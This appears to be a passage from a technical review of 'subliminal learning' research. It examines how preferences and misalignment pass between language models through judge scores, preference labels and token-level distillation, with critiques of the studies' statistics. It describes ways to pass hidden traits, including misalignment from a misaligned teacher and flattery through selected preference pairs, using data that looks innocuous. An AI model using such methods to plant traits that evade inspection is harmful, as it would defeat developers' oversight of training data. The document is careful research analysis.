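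There is reason to expect absorption to be better than chance when the judge starts as a copy of the policy and its scores are log-probabilities. $k$ is the rise in a list's log-probability when a small parameter change makes the model favour elephants over tigers. The difference between the two judges' scores, $d$, is also a change in that list's log-probability, produced by a prompt or by fine-tuning that gives the same model the same preference. If the small parameter change affected number lists in the same way as the prompt or fine-tuning, $d$ would be nearly proportional to $k$ and absorption would be close to 1. The measured values are far lower, so the side effects on number lists are evidently rather different.

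For fine-tuned judges, this reasoning leads to a counterpart of the theorem about imitation. Suppose the judges' parameters are $\theta_0 + \delta_E$ and $\theta_0 + \delta_T$, both close to the policy's. Their scores for a list $y$ then differ by about $(\delta_E - \delta_T)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)$. Leaving out GRPO's standardising and averaging over the policy's lists, the difference between the two policies' first updates is proportional to

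$$F\,(\delta_E - \delta_T), \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\;\nabla\log\pi^\top\big]$$

The product of this vector with $\delta_E - \delta_T$ can't be negative because it is an average of squares. So on average, the scores alone move the two policies apart in the direction in which their judges differ.

As with imitation, that direction may have little to do with the preference, and $\nabla B \cdot F(\delta_E - \delta_T)$ can have either sign. The guaranteed part also seems very small in practice. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* found a cosine of about 0.002 between the first update's direction and the difference between the fine-tuned judges' parameters, and concluded that the scores don't move the student toward its judge's weights.

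This argument for a positive correlation depends on the score being the log-probability of the answer. It doesn't apply to a reward model with its own scoring layer, or to a judge that writes a grade from 1 to 10, even if the reward model and the policy share a starting model. The formula with $d$ and $k$ still describes the first update in these cases.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. A student model trained to imitate number lists written by the prompted teacher model acquired a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the lists, nearly all of the preference's transfer to the student disappeared.

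The strength of an animal's vector also predicted whether the preference for that animal would transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on each of three models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the untrained model name that animal, and none of the four preferences transferred.

By this account, a judge with an animal prompt scores lists by how probable they are under a steered copy of the policy. The policy could raise its scores by acquiring the same steering vector, which would make it prefer the animal too. It could also raise them in many other ways, such as by writing shorter lists. The evidence from imitation doesn't show which of these GRPO would reinforce.

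Blank and colleagues' explanation for why traits rarely pass between different models applies more directly to scores. When they added Qwen's own vector to Qwen, it became better at predicting number lists that a prompted Qwen had written. When they added OLMo's own vector to OLMo, another open model, it became worse at predicting Qwen's lists. The same preference evidently leaves different traces in different models' number lists. A judge built on another model would then favour different lists, and we would have little reason to expect its $d$ to match the policy's $k$. This fits *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, which found emission with such judges but did not establish transfer.

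In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens that pass a teacher's preference to a student. Teachers with different favourite animals would choose different next tokens at only about 5 to 18% of the positions in a list. Students trained only on these "divergence tokens" still acquired the preference, while students trained on all the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

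The log-probability of a list is a sum over its tokens, so the difference between two judges' scores is also a sum, and positions where the judges agree add little to it. In imitation, each divergence token has its own effect on the student. GRPO instead gives every token in a list the same advantage, including the many that had nothing to do with the trait, which should make the signal noisier but may not remove it. Schrodi and colleagues also found that imitation passes on a trait much less reliably when the prompts are reworded or when the data mixes lists from teachers built on different models. It would be worth testing whether averaging the scores of judges built on different models also makes the trait less likely to pass on.

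### After the first update

The formula describes one small step, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* trains for 80 steps. After the first update, the two policies have different parameters, so they write different lists, and the same list can have a different $k$ for each policy. The scores of an unchanged judge may push the policy toward elephants at first and toward tigers later.

Up to step 16, the push that the researchers calculated from the starting policy's $k$ correlated weakly with the actual change in preference, at about 0.2. After that, the correlation disappeared and then turned slightly negative. The researchers also recalculated $\nabla B$ at saved points during training and multiplied it by the actual change in parameters up to the next saved point. This gave the correct direction of the change in preference in 59 of 60 intervals, which confirms that the preference responds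 to parameter changes roughly as the gradient predicts. This method can't forecast the outcome, because the actual change in parameters is known only after training.

Absorption at the starting policy is therefore better evidence about the average of many runs than about any single run. In these experiments, most of the differences between runs arose between steps 24 and 48, when the starting policy's $k$ was no longer a useful guide.

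The optimiser is another source of error. The formula assumes that each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses AdamW, a standard optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. A parameter with small gradients can therefore move about as far as one with large gradients.

Changing the optimizer can reverse the direction in which a preference moves, even with the same scores and the same policy. Suppose a model has two parameters, an update has the gradient (10, 0.1), and $\nabla B$ is (0.1, −1). A plain gradient step changes the margin in proportion to $10 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 1 = +0.9$. AdamW's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, so the change is proportional to $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$.

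AdamW's steps also depend on the part of the scores that the two judges share, which cancelled in $d$. AdamW rescales the whole gradient, which comes mostly from this shared part. Its first step is nearly the same for both judges where the shared part of the gradient is large, but the trait can determine which way a parameter moves where that part is close to zero.

Most of the alignment that absorption measures runs through the model's internal state at the first token of the text. In the experiments, this route carried 76 to 85% of the plain gradient but only 0.6 to 13% of AdamW's update. When the researchers blocked it during training, the preference still transferred. So absorption can predict the direction of transfer across many pairs of judges without correctly identifying the part of the network responsible.

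Transfer through imitation seems to require an optimiser of this kind. Blank and colleagues found that students trained with plain stochastic gradient descent didn't acquire the teacher's vector. A few parameters had such large gradients that they outweighed a small, consistent push toward the trait at every step. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, scales down the updates to those parameters. Transfer through scores may also require such an optimiser, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* trained every policy with AdamW, so its results can't show whether a policy would still pick up a judge's preference with a plainer one.

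## Experiments with preference labels and token-level teacher scores

A judge's scores can change a policy's preference if they favour number lists that happen to shift that preference when reinforced. Before anyone tested this with reinforcement learning, researchers at ETH Zurich tried a narrower channel, in which a judge decided only which lists a student should favour and which it should avoid.

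### Labels from a judge that loves cats

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, the student and the judge are separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student has an ordinary prompt that mentions no animal. Each request contains a few numbers, such as "796, 689, 494", and an instruction to add up to ten more. The student writes five lists per request, and the researchers discard any that break the instructions.

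The judge's system prompt tells it that it loves cats (or lions, or pandas) and thinks about them all the time. The judge doesn't write anything. The researchers calculate the log-probability that it would produce each list, then subtract the log-probability under a neutral prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"):

$$\Delta s(y) = \log p(y \mid x, \text{cat prompt}) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{neutral prompt})$$

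For each request, the list with the highest difference becomes the chosen answer and the list with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the five differences are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.6, the list with 0.8 is chosen and the list with −0.6 is rejected, regardless of how probable either list is under the neutral prompt.

One student then trains on these pairs with DPO, and another trains on only the chosen lists with supervised fine-tuning. Other students train with the chosen and rejected lists swapped. For control students, the neutral judge alone picks the pairs, with its most probable list as the chosen answer and its least probable as the rejected one.

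The test is a multiple-choice question about the student's favourite animal, asked in 50 wordings. The options are cat, lion, panda, penguin and phoenix. The table shows how much the preference for the judge's animal shifted relative to the control student.

| Judge's animal | Training | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Supervised fine-tuning | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 |
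| Cat | DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | Supervised fine-tuning | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 |
| Lion | DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | Supervised fine-tuning | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |
| Panda | DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The paper gives no unit for these numbers. They are probably percentage points, since a gap of 13.34 in log units would make one student over 600,000 times as likely as the other to pick the cat.

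All twelve shifts go in the expected direction. The gap between normal and swapped labels is better evidence than either column alone, because the control student learned to favour typical lists, which could have shifted its animal preference. Under DPO, the normal and swapped students also saw the same lists, so any systematic gap between them must come from the direction of the labels.

It is less clear how reliably the result would repeat. After DPO, the normal student gave the cat a higher probability than the swapped student did in 82% of the 50 wordings. The figure was 96% for the lion and 52% for the panda, the latter close to chance. The paper's margins of error match the sampling error for 50 independent questions, but the 50 wordings are versions of one question. The paper also reports no repeated training runs with other random seeds.

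The researchers suspect that the results for pandas were poor because the judge's original preference for them was weaker. The student could acquire the preference from number lists, because imitating lists written by a teacher that preferred pandas shifted it by 4.64, compared with 6.52 for cats and 1.40 for lions. The paper reports that DPO had a larger overall effect than imitation for cats and lions, but it measures DPO by the gap between two oppositely trained students and imitation by the shift of a single student. Measured only by the shift from the control, DPO had a larger effect than imitation for lions but not for cats.

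In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge to label. The gaps grew to 1.92 for cats, 3.72 for lions and 1.92 for pandas with supervised fine-tuning, but shrank to 8.24, 9.58 and 0.18 with DPO. The abstract mentions only that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds, which is true of supervised fine-tuning, the weaker method, but not of DPO.

### How much a label can carry

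The paper describes its labels as carrying only one bit per sample, but each pair can carry up to $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. One bit is the limit when a judge compares two fixed answers. Here the judge also determines which two of the five lists make up the pair, and there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pick a chosen and a rejected list. DPO used up to 30,000 pairs, so the limit for the whole run is about 130,000 bits rather than 30,000. For supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen list, the limit is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits per example.

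Even 30,000 bits would be ample for one preference, so the higher limit matters less than what information the bits carry. Subtracting the neutral judge's scores makes the bits far more informative about the trait. Suppose the trait accounts for 1% of the variance in a judge's scores, the rest is independent of the trait, and both parts are normally distributed. For two random lists, an ordinary label based on the full scores would match the trait's preference about 53% of the time and carry about 0.003 bits about which list the trait favours. If the subtraction removed everything but the trait, the label would always match and carry one bit.

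An invented share of 1% is plausible, since the trait made up 0.4 to 4% of the judges' effect in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Like the subtraction, picking the two extremes out of five lists helps pass on the trait. If the differences follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of five lists is about twice the gap between two random ones. Developers who collect ordinary preference labels wouldn't normally do either, so the experiment shows that labels can pass on a trait under favourable conditions but gives little evidence of how often they do so in practice.

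The subtraction also leaves in effects other than the love of cats. A prompt about loving any animal differs from "You are a helpful assistant" in length and tone, and these differences can change which lists are probable. A cat judge and a lion judge might therefore favour many of the same lists. To test this, the researchers checked whether the judge's own animal moved more than the others. It did when they replaced the student's original request with "Produce numbers" for the judging step, but they write that clear consistency across animals remains a challenge. Results were also inconsistent for students that imitated a teacher's lists, where the pattern did not hold for lions.

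### Labels from a verdict

Most judges compare answers by giving a verdict, so the researchers also tested verdicts. The student wrote two lists, and the judge had to reply with the letter of the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The researchers took the probabilities of the two letters, averaged them over both orders of presentation, and trained students on the resulting labels with DPO.

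When the judge was the original model with the animal only in its prompt, the normal student (trained on the judge's labels) preferred the judge's animal more than the swapped student (trained on the opposite labels) did in 34% of wordings for pandas, 12% for lions and 0% for cats. The normal student liked cats less than the swapped student did in every wording, which is a complete separation in the wrong direction. The paper instead treats the results as a failure to separate the two students and as a sign of robustness.

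The judge's preference about cats may not be the cause of these results. This design does not subtract the effect of a neutral judge's labels, so the labels reflect everything the judge favours in a list, such as its length or the size of its numbers. Swapping the labels reverses all of these preferences, including the one about cats. If favouring long lists happened to move the student away from cats, the normal labels would have that effect and the swapped labels would move it towards cats, regardless of the judge's preference about cats. Labels from a second judge with a preference about a different animal would help to distinguish these explanations.

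Judges that had first acquired their preference through training gave mixed results. With the animal prompt added, the win rates were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The researchers call these results preliminary. The evidence for transfer through labels is firmer in the version that subtracts log-probabilities, which requires access to the judge's internal probabilities.

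A model can also pass on a trait by selecting which labelled preference pairs another model trains on. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), a teacher prompted to answer in Spanish selects a subset of a preference dataset that contains no Spanish, and a model trained on that subset answers in Spanish. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies the method to flattery and misalignment, with a small OLMo model as the teacher. After DPO on the selected pairs, the teacher's base model and four unrelated models all showed more of the trait than they did after training on a random subset.

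Transfer to unrelated models suggests that ordinary text can transmit traits in ways that number lists don't. The answers have tone, style and content that many models associate with the same traits, even where a reader would notice nothing. So a selected pair can transmit a trait without depending on a quirk of one network.

### Labels from people in four countries

Human raters also have traits that could influence their labels. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* describes a small Stanford study of whether a model picks up a country's opinions from feedback on everyday conversations. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), leaving out conversations about values or controversial topics. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B per country with DPO and compared each copy's answers to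 international opinion surveys with those of people in each country.

They found no reliable sign of transfer. For each model, they calculated how much better it matched its own country than the other three, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The differences were +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean, and every confidence interval included zero.

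Four identical models would have produced much the same pattern of "own-country advantages". All the models matched American and British opinions at about 0.74 and Chilean and Mexican opinions at about 0.70 to 0.72. A single model that scored 0.74, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.72 on the four countries, in that order, would have advantages of +0.02, +0.02, −0.03 and −0.01. Comparing different models on the same country's opinions avoids this problem. In that comparison, the British model matched Chilean opinions slightly better than the Chilean model did.

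The models differed a little in style. The American model used more colons and the British model more question marks, but a classifier correctly identified which model wrote a text only 53% of the time, and its accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points between tests. With one model per country and 22 style features compared, a few small differences could easily come from chance or the random seed.

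Even a positive result would have been a different phenomenon from the transfer from a cat-loving judge. That judge is a copy of the student's original model with a different system prompt, so both models' probabilities depend on nearly the same parameters. Human raters have no such connection to the model. Their opinions, if they passed to it, would more likely do so through visible habits that the model already associates with those opinions, such as a polite or blunt tone. Raters within a country also disagree with each other, and their conversations differ from those in other countries, so a difference between two models might come from the texts rather than the choices. Given the 600 pairs and the very small model, the null result is therefore weak evidence against transfer from human raters and hardly any evidence about model judges.

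### A score for every token

A teacher can guide a student more closely by scoring each token it writes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher evaluates each token in its context. The score for token $y_i$ is

$$r_i = \log \pi_T(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_s(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability, $\pi_s$ the student's, and $y_{<i}$ the tokens so far. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher would have given it 30%, the score is +0.41 and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher would have given it 10%, the score is −0.69. Only a student that matches the teacher on its own text gets a score of zero everywhere.

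Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether this passes on misalignment. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers in one of twelve narrow areas, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts. Each student started from the same aligned model and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering many topics.

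Students learned from the teacher in one of three ways. Some imitated the teacher's answers, and others matched its full probability distribution for the next token at each point in those answers. In both cases, another language model first removed answers that looked misaligned. A third set learned by on-policy distillation, using the teacher's scores on the students' own tokens. The table shows the average share of misaligned but coherent answers on test questions from all twelve areas.

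| Starting model | Teacher | Student: imitation | Student: full distribution | Student: token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

Training on token scores passed on about as much misalignment as training on full distributions, and more than imitation. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and reported the best run, so the figures are closer to what each method can pass on than to what it typically does.

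Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation simply reinforces the few bad answers that an aligned student writes by chance. They removed such answers before every update, which left 80 to 85% of the samples. The students still became just as misaligned. For Llama, the rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the rates for the other two models were similarly close.

The remaining text was still more closely related to the trait than number lists are to cats. The filter removed only answers below a threshold, so an answer that leaned slightly towards bad advice could pass. A misaligned teacher would give such phrasing higher scores. Mathematics leaves much less room for this, so Askin and colleagues also trained Llama students on mathematics problems. On a smaller set of test questions, the starting model was misaligned 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.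 Token scores raised the students to 67.2% with the general prompts but only 24.5% with mathematics, even though the mathematics runs used more than six times as many samples per pass through the data. With mathematics, imitation reached 25.6% and full distributions 31.8%, although another table in the paper gives 28.0% for what appears to be the same condition.

An increase from 6.7% to 24.5% is still large for training on mathematics. Any kind of training can weaken a model's safety training, which might explain some of the increase. But students that began misaligned became aligned again with an aligned teacher on every kind of data tested, so whether mathematics training pushes students towards misalignment depends on the teacher.

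In a further experiment with Qwen, one model wrote the answers and another, the teacher, supplied the distributions. When the teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring and the writer was misaligned on sports summaries, the students gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions. When the roles were reversed, they gave misaligned answers to 5.0% of those questions. Which behaviour the students acquired therefore depended mainly on the teacher.

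### The teacher's full distribution

Token scores cover only the words the student wrote, while a full distribution also covers every word it could have written, including the name of the teacher's favourite animal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied on-policy distillation with full distributions, mostly using Pythia-160M, a small research model without instruction tuning.

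Researchers fine-tuned a teacher on synthetic documents that presented bears as the animal people love most. A student continued ordinary documents from their first 64 tokens, and the researchers removed any text that mentioned bears or related words. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Control students learned from a "placebo teacher" trained on documents that mentioned no animals.

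The preference passed to every student in the main comparisons, including those whose starting parameters or pretraining data differed from the teacher's. In a wider set of 30 teacher-student pairs built on different models, it passed in 26. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built on the student's own base model did. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

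Much of this transfer may be fairly direct. A teacher with a preference for bears may give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and a student that matches the full distribution learns to do the same. Tang and colleagues tested this in a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed all single-token spellings of ten animal names from the calculation, the transfer fell sharply. Some remained when teacher and student shared a base model, but almost none remained when the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was the larger Pythia-410M. Some of the remaining tokens may also have been related to bears.

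This makes the result less relevant to an ordinary reward model, which scores a finished answer and provides no probabilities for words the policy didn't write. The result still weakens the case that a trait can pass only between models with the same starting parameters. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting parameters when students imitated number lists, but the effect was much smaller. In the runs where a Pythia student exceeded every control, the median increase in the target animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base model and 0.8 points when both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed.

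They also found that imitation can pass on a preference with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) if the learning rate is much higher than with Adam. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer with plain SGD, but their result probably depends on the settings and doesn't show that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser.

### From a full distribution to a label

For a judge or teacher that evaluates text by its log-probability, these signals have a strict order, because each is computed from the one before it and discards some of its information. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the full distribution for a 100-token answer contains about 12.8 million probabilities. Keeping only the probabilities of the tokens that the student wrote leaves 100 numbers. Adding up their logarithms gives one score for the answer, and comparing the scores of two answers gives a label.

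This order limits what each signal can reveal, but it doesn't predict how much of a trait a student acquires. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, token scores did as well as full distributions, though the students also wrote their own training text, which may have made up for the narrower signal. Tang and colleagues found more transfer when they kept only the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens than when they kept all tokens.

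There is a mathematical reason why a token score can do nearly as well. At any position in the student's text, the average update over the tokens it might write is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_s}\big[(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_s(v))\,\nabla \log \pi_s(v)\big] = -\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

which is the update that the full distribution would give. Scoring only the sampled token makes each update noisier without changing its average direction. The equality fails if researchers discard every text that mentions a bear, because the sampled tokens then never include the word, while the full distribution still contains its probability.

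Combining the token scores into one score per answer adds more noise. Suppose a trait affects one token in a list of 100, and each token's score also varies independently by about one point for other reasons. The noise around the trait's effect is about one point in the token scores, but about ten points in a single score, which combines the noise of all 100 tokens. The student would therefore need about a hundred times as many answers to get an equally clear signal. A label also discards how far apart the two scores were. Subtracting a neutral judge's scores before making the label removes much of the noise, because the two judges score most tokens nearly the same. This is probably why labels could shift a preference for cats or lions in the ETH Zurich experiment, even though they carry less information than any of the other signals.

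## The experiment with reinforcement learning on a judge's scores

The labels in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* depended on subtracting a neutral judge's scores, a step that ordinary training leaves out. In an October 2026 preprint, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Keuntae Kim and Yong Suk Choi of Hanyang University tested whether a trait still passes to a policy trained on a judge's whole score.

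### Students, judges and lists

Each student is one of two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B. Some students write lists of invented words, and others write lists of numbers with two decimals, such as 3.45. A number list may contain only digits, full stops, commas and spaces, so it can't name anything. A word list may not contain either of the animal names under test. Lists that break these rules get the lowest score in their group of eight, and students soon learn to follow the rules. Among Llama students writing words, about 53% of lists were valid at the start and about 98% at the end.

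The judge is a copy of the student's starting model that gets its favourite animal either from its prompt or from fine-tuning on 400 questions about preferences. The researchers used six pairs of animals, including elephant and tiger, sloth and lemur, and warbler and slug. Two students, two kinds of text, two kinds of judge and six animal pairs make 48 conditions. Before applying any judge, the researchers excluded the two conditions in which Qwen students wrote words and the animals were shrew and cuttlefish, because only 29% of the starting model's lists were valid.

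The students train in pairs, one with each animal's judge. As before, $S$ is half the difference between the changes in their preference margins, but it is now measured after all 80 updates. A positive $S$ means the two students moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. Each condition has between 8 and 28 pairs.

If the judge's animal made no difference, swapping the two judges' labels would only change the sign of a pair's $S$. The researchers therefore compare a condition's average $S$ with the averages they would get by flipping the signs of its pairs in every possible combination. With 46 conditions, a few would pass this test by luck, so the researchers also calculate a value $q$ for each condition. It estimates the share of false findings if they accept that condition and all those with stronger evidence.

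### Eighteen conditions out of 46

Kim and Choi count transfer as established in a condition if $p$ is below 0.05 and $q$ is below 0.10. Eighteen conditions met this standard, 17 with $q$ below 0.05 and one with $q$ at 0.056. In all 18, the students moved toward their judges' preferences.

| Student and text | Judges with a prompt | Fine-tuned judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, words | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
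| Llama, numbers | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen, words | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen, numbers | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 2.3 of the 46 conditions should pass in each direction by chance, but 22 passed in the judges' direction and 2 in the opposite direction.

The exact count is less certain. Every condition started with eight pairs of students. The researchers later added pairs to 35 conditions, and all 18 successes are among those 35. They say they added pairs mainly where they expected the test to be weak. Choosing where to add pairs after seeing the first results can inflate the number of successes, but testing only the added pairs avoids this problem. On those pairs, the average $S$ was positive in 27 of the 35 conditions, and 11 met the standard, all in the judges' direction. A stricter correction, which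 allows for any dependence between conditions, leaves 10 of the original 18 successes.

The LessWrong post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that researchers studying fragile effects like this one are tempted to concentrate on the traits that transferred and drop the others. Kim and Choi chose six animal pairs for the whole grid and report every condition, including the 28 in which they did not establish transfer.

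In one of the successful conditions, the text hinted at an animal. Qwen students writing words under the warbler and slug judges often produced "squishy", "gooey" and "slithery", which the slug judge favoured. Such words appeared in 13 to 18% of their lists during the first 16 updates and had disappeared by update 48. The researchers attribute to them about 16% of the alignment between scores and preference during training. Excluding this condition leaves 17 successful ones.

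The effects are small, with an average $S$ of 0.035 across the 18 conditions. With an $S$ of this size, a student that starts out three times as likely to name the elephant as the tiger would end up about 3.1 times as likely under the elephant judge and 2.9 times as likely under the tiger judge, ignoring any shift the two students share. These two ratios differ by a factor of 1.07, and this factor ranges from 1.02 to 1.18 across the conditions. The researchers measured the students in the low-precision arithmetic used for training, which hides part of the change in their weights. In eight conditions that they measured again at higher precision, $S$ was 1.3 to 5 times larger.

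Random variation between pairs of runs is about as large as the effect. Within the same condition, $S$ typically differs from the average by about 0.03, so a single pair provides almost no evidence about whether a trait transfers. Longer training may also undo the effect. When the researchers trained Llama students for 160 updates in one condition, without lowering the learning rate, $S$ rose to 0.100 near update 48 and then fell to 0.018.

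### Whether the students' answers changed

The researchers calculated the preference margin from unfinished sentences, but a user would see only the answers the student writes. In 12 conditions, they also asked the trained students to choose between the two animals, sampled 50 answers to each prompt, and counted the answers that began with either animal's name.

The students' choices moved in the judges' direction in two conditions, where the two students in a pair differed by an average of 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points in how often they chose the first animal. The condition with the 1.7-point difference is not among the 18 with established transfer. In a third condition, the choices moved against the judges by 1.3 points. The lowest $q$ among the 12 results is 0.28, so this is weak evidence that the training changed anything a user would notice.

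One reason is that a student can become more likely to write one form of a name and less likely to write another. For Llama students writing numbers under the prompted warbler and slug judges, the margin for the capitalised singular ("Warbler") rose by 0.18, while the margin for the capitalised plural fell by 0.17. Under the sloth and lemur judges, $S$ was about twice as large, but the margin for the lowercase form fell by 0.31 and the students' choices did not change. A general liking for sloths should make every form of the word more likely. Training seems to have changed these students' probabilities for particular strings in particular contexts, which is less than most people mean by a preference.

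Other measurements suggest a slightly broader effect. After Qwen students had trained on numbers under fine-tuned warbler and slug judges, the researchers measured the probabilities of the experiment's twelve animal names. In all eight pairs tested, the warbler's probability rose more than any other animal's in the student with the warbler judge, relative to the other student, so training had not simply made animal names in general more likely. They also measured how probable each name was as the first word of a reply to an open question. This measure moved towards the judge's animal in three of the 21 conditions where it was usable, and transfer had been established in all three.

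### Removing the difference between the judges

The strongest evidence that the trait passed through the scores comes from the experiment with averaged scores mentioned earlier. Both judges scored every list during training, and the researchers split each student's reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half the difference between its own judge's score and the other's, $s$. They then trained on

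$$r = c + \alpha s$$

If a list gets −20 from the sloth judge and −22 from the lemur judge, $c$ is −21, and $s$ is +1 for the sloth judge's student and −1 for the other. Each student gets its own judge's score when $\alpha = 1$, as in the main experiment, and both get −21 when $\alpha = 0$. The table gives the average $S$ over eight pairs in the two conditions tested. Both conditions used Llama students and the sloth and lemur judges.

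| Condition | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, fine-tuned judges | −0.034 | +0.073 | +0.118 |
| Numbers, judges with a prompt | +0.004 | +0.089 | +0.045 |

Removing the difference between the judges lowered $S$ by 0.107 in the first condition ($p = 0.023$) and by 0.084 in the second ($p = 0.031$). The students still produced valid lists just as often, and their distributions moved nearly as far from the starting model (a KL divergence of 1.04 instead of 1.13 in the first condition, and 0.89 instead of 0.92 in the second). The shared part of the score was enough to teach the format and produce almost all of the policy's change, but the students moved apart in their judges' directions only when the reward included the difference. That difference makes up a few per cent of the reward's variance, so someone reading the scores would mostly see the effects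 of a list's length and typicality.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the second condition, eight other pairs trained on the ordinary reward had an average $S$ of only 0.031, which suggests that the eight pairs used here overstate the effect. The −0.034 in the first condition must be chance, since both students had the same reward, and it is as large as the average effect in the main experiment. Doubling the difference between the judges gave no further support, because $S$ rose in one condition and fell in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

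In the same two conditions, the researchers replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values from −3.5 to +3.5, keeping only their order. $S$ hardly changed, going from 0.073 to 0.060 in the first condition and from 0.089 to 0.095 in the second. The ranking of the lists was enough to pass on the trait, so rounding the scores would probably help only where it created ties.

Two other changes weakened the effect without removing it. The judge's score is a sum over tokens, so it favours short lists. In the second condition, $S$ fell from 0.089 to 0.033 when the researchers divided the score by the number of tokens. They also tried subtracting the starting model's log-probability for each list, which removes any advantage a list gets from being typical of that model. This gave an $S$ of 0.043, with all eight pairs in the judges' direction. In both cases the policy moved only about a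 sixth as far, so the trait's effect shrank less than the rest of the training signal did. A strong KL penalty might not stop the trait from transferring either. The 18 successes include Qwen students writing numbers under prompted elephant and tiger judges, even though students in that group of conditions ended with a KL divergence of only about 0.09 from the starting model.

### Love, hate and a mention

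These results do not show which feature of the judge passed to the student. The sloth judge's prompt states an attitude, but it also contains the word "sloth", and the word alone could change the probabilities the judge assigns to lists.

When students wrote invented words, the judges tended to favour strings that shared letters with their own animal's name. With numbers, each prompt made the judge favour slightly larger or smaller ones. This preference was unrelated to the animals' size, and the order of the twelve animals differed between Llama and Qwen. It also depended surprisingly little on whether the prompt told the judge to love or hate the animal. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate", the direction of the preference stayed the same for 10 of the 12 animals in Llama and 9 of 12 in Qwen.

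The researchers then trained students under judges with the changed prompts in six conditions. The original judges, prompted to love their animals, produced transfer in five of them. Judges prompted to hate their animals produced it in three, and judges whose prompts said only that they had "read about" them produced it in two. In one condition with Qwen students writing words, $S$ was 0.038 under judges prompted to love otters or beavers and 0.053 under judges prompted to hate them. The student whose judge was prompted to hate otters moved towards otters, compared with the student whose judge was prompted to hate beavers.

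Naming an animal in the judge's prompt changed the judge's scores in a way that sometimes made the same name more probable in the student. This is better described as an effect of the name than as an inherited preference, since the judge's preference was the opposite of the student's. The attitude in the prompt still mattered in some conditions. For Llama students writing numbers under the sloth and lemur judges, $S$ fell from 0.089 to 0.016 when "love" was changed to "hate".

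To test preference more fairly, the researchers wrote prompts that named both animals in the same order and differed only in which animal the judge was told to like and which to dislike. One prompt was "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other was "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." Emission fell to at most a fifth of its previous level. They trained 24 pairs of Llama students in each of two conditions, and the average $S$ over both was 0.018 ($p = 0.057$). This result is consistent with either a weaker effect or no effect. In a third condition, with Qwen students, training barely changed the policy.

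The result was clearer for the fine-tuned judges whose preferences came from comparisons that named both animals. Their students moved a normal distance from the starting model. Across three conditions with eight pairs each, the average $S$ was −0.017, compared with +0.023 for the original fine-tuned judges on the same pairs, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.001$). A policy can therefore be trained on the scores of a judge with a real preference without shifting detectably towards that preference. The two kinds of fine-tuning data also differed in the structure of their questions, so the repeated animal name may not be the only reason the original judges succeeded.

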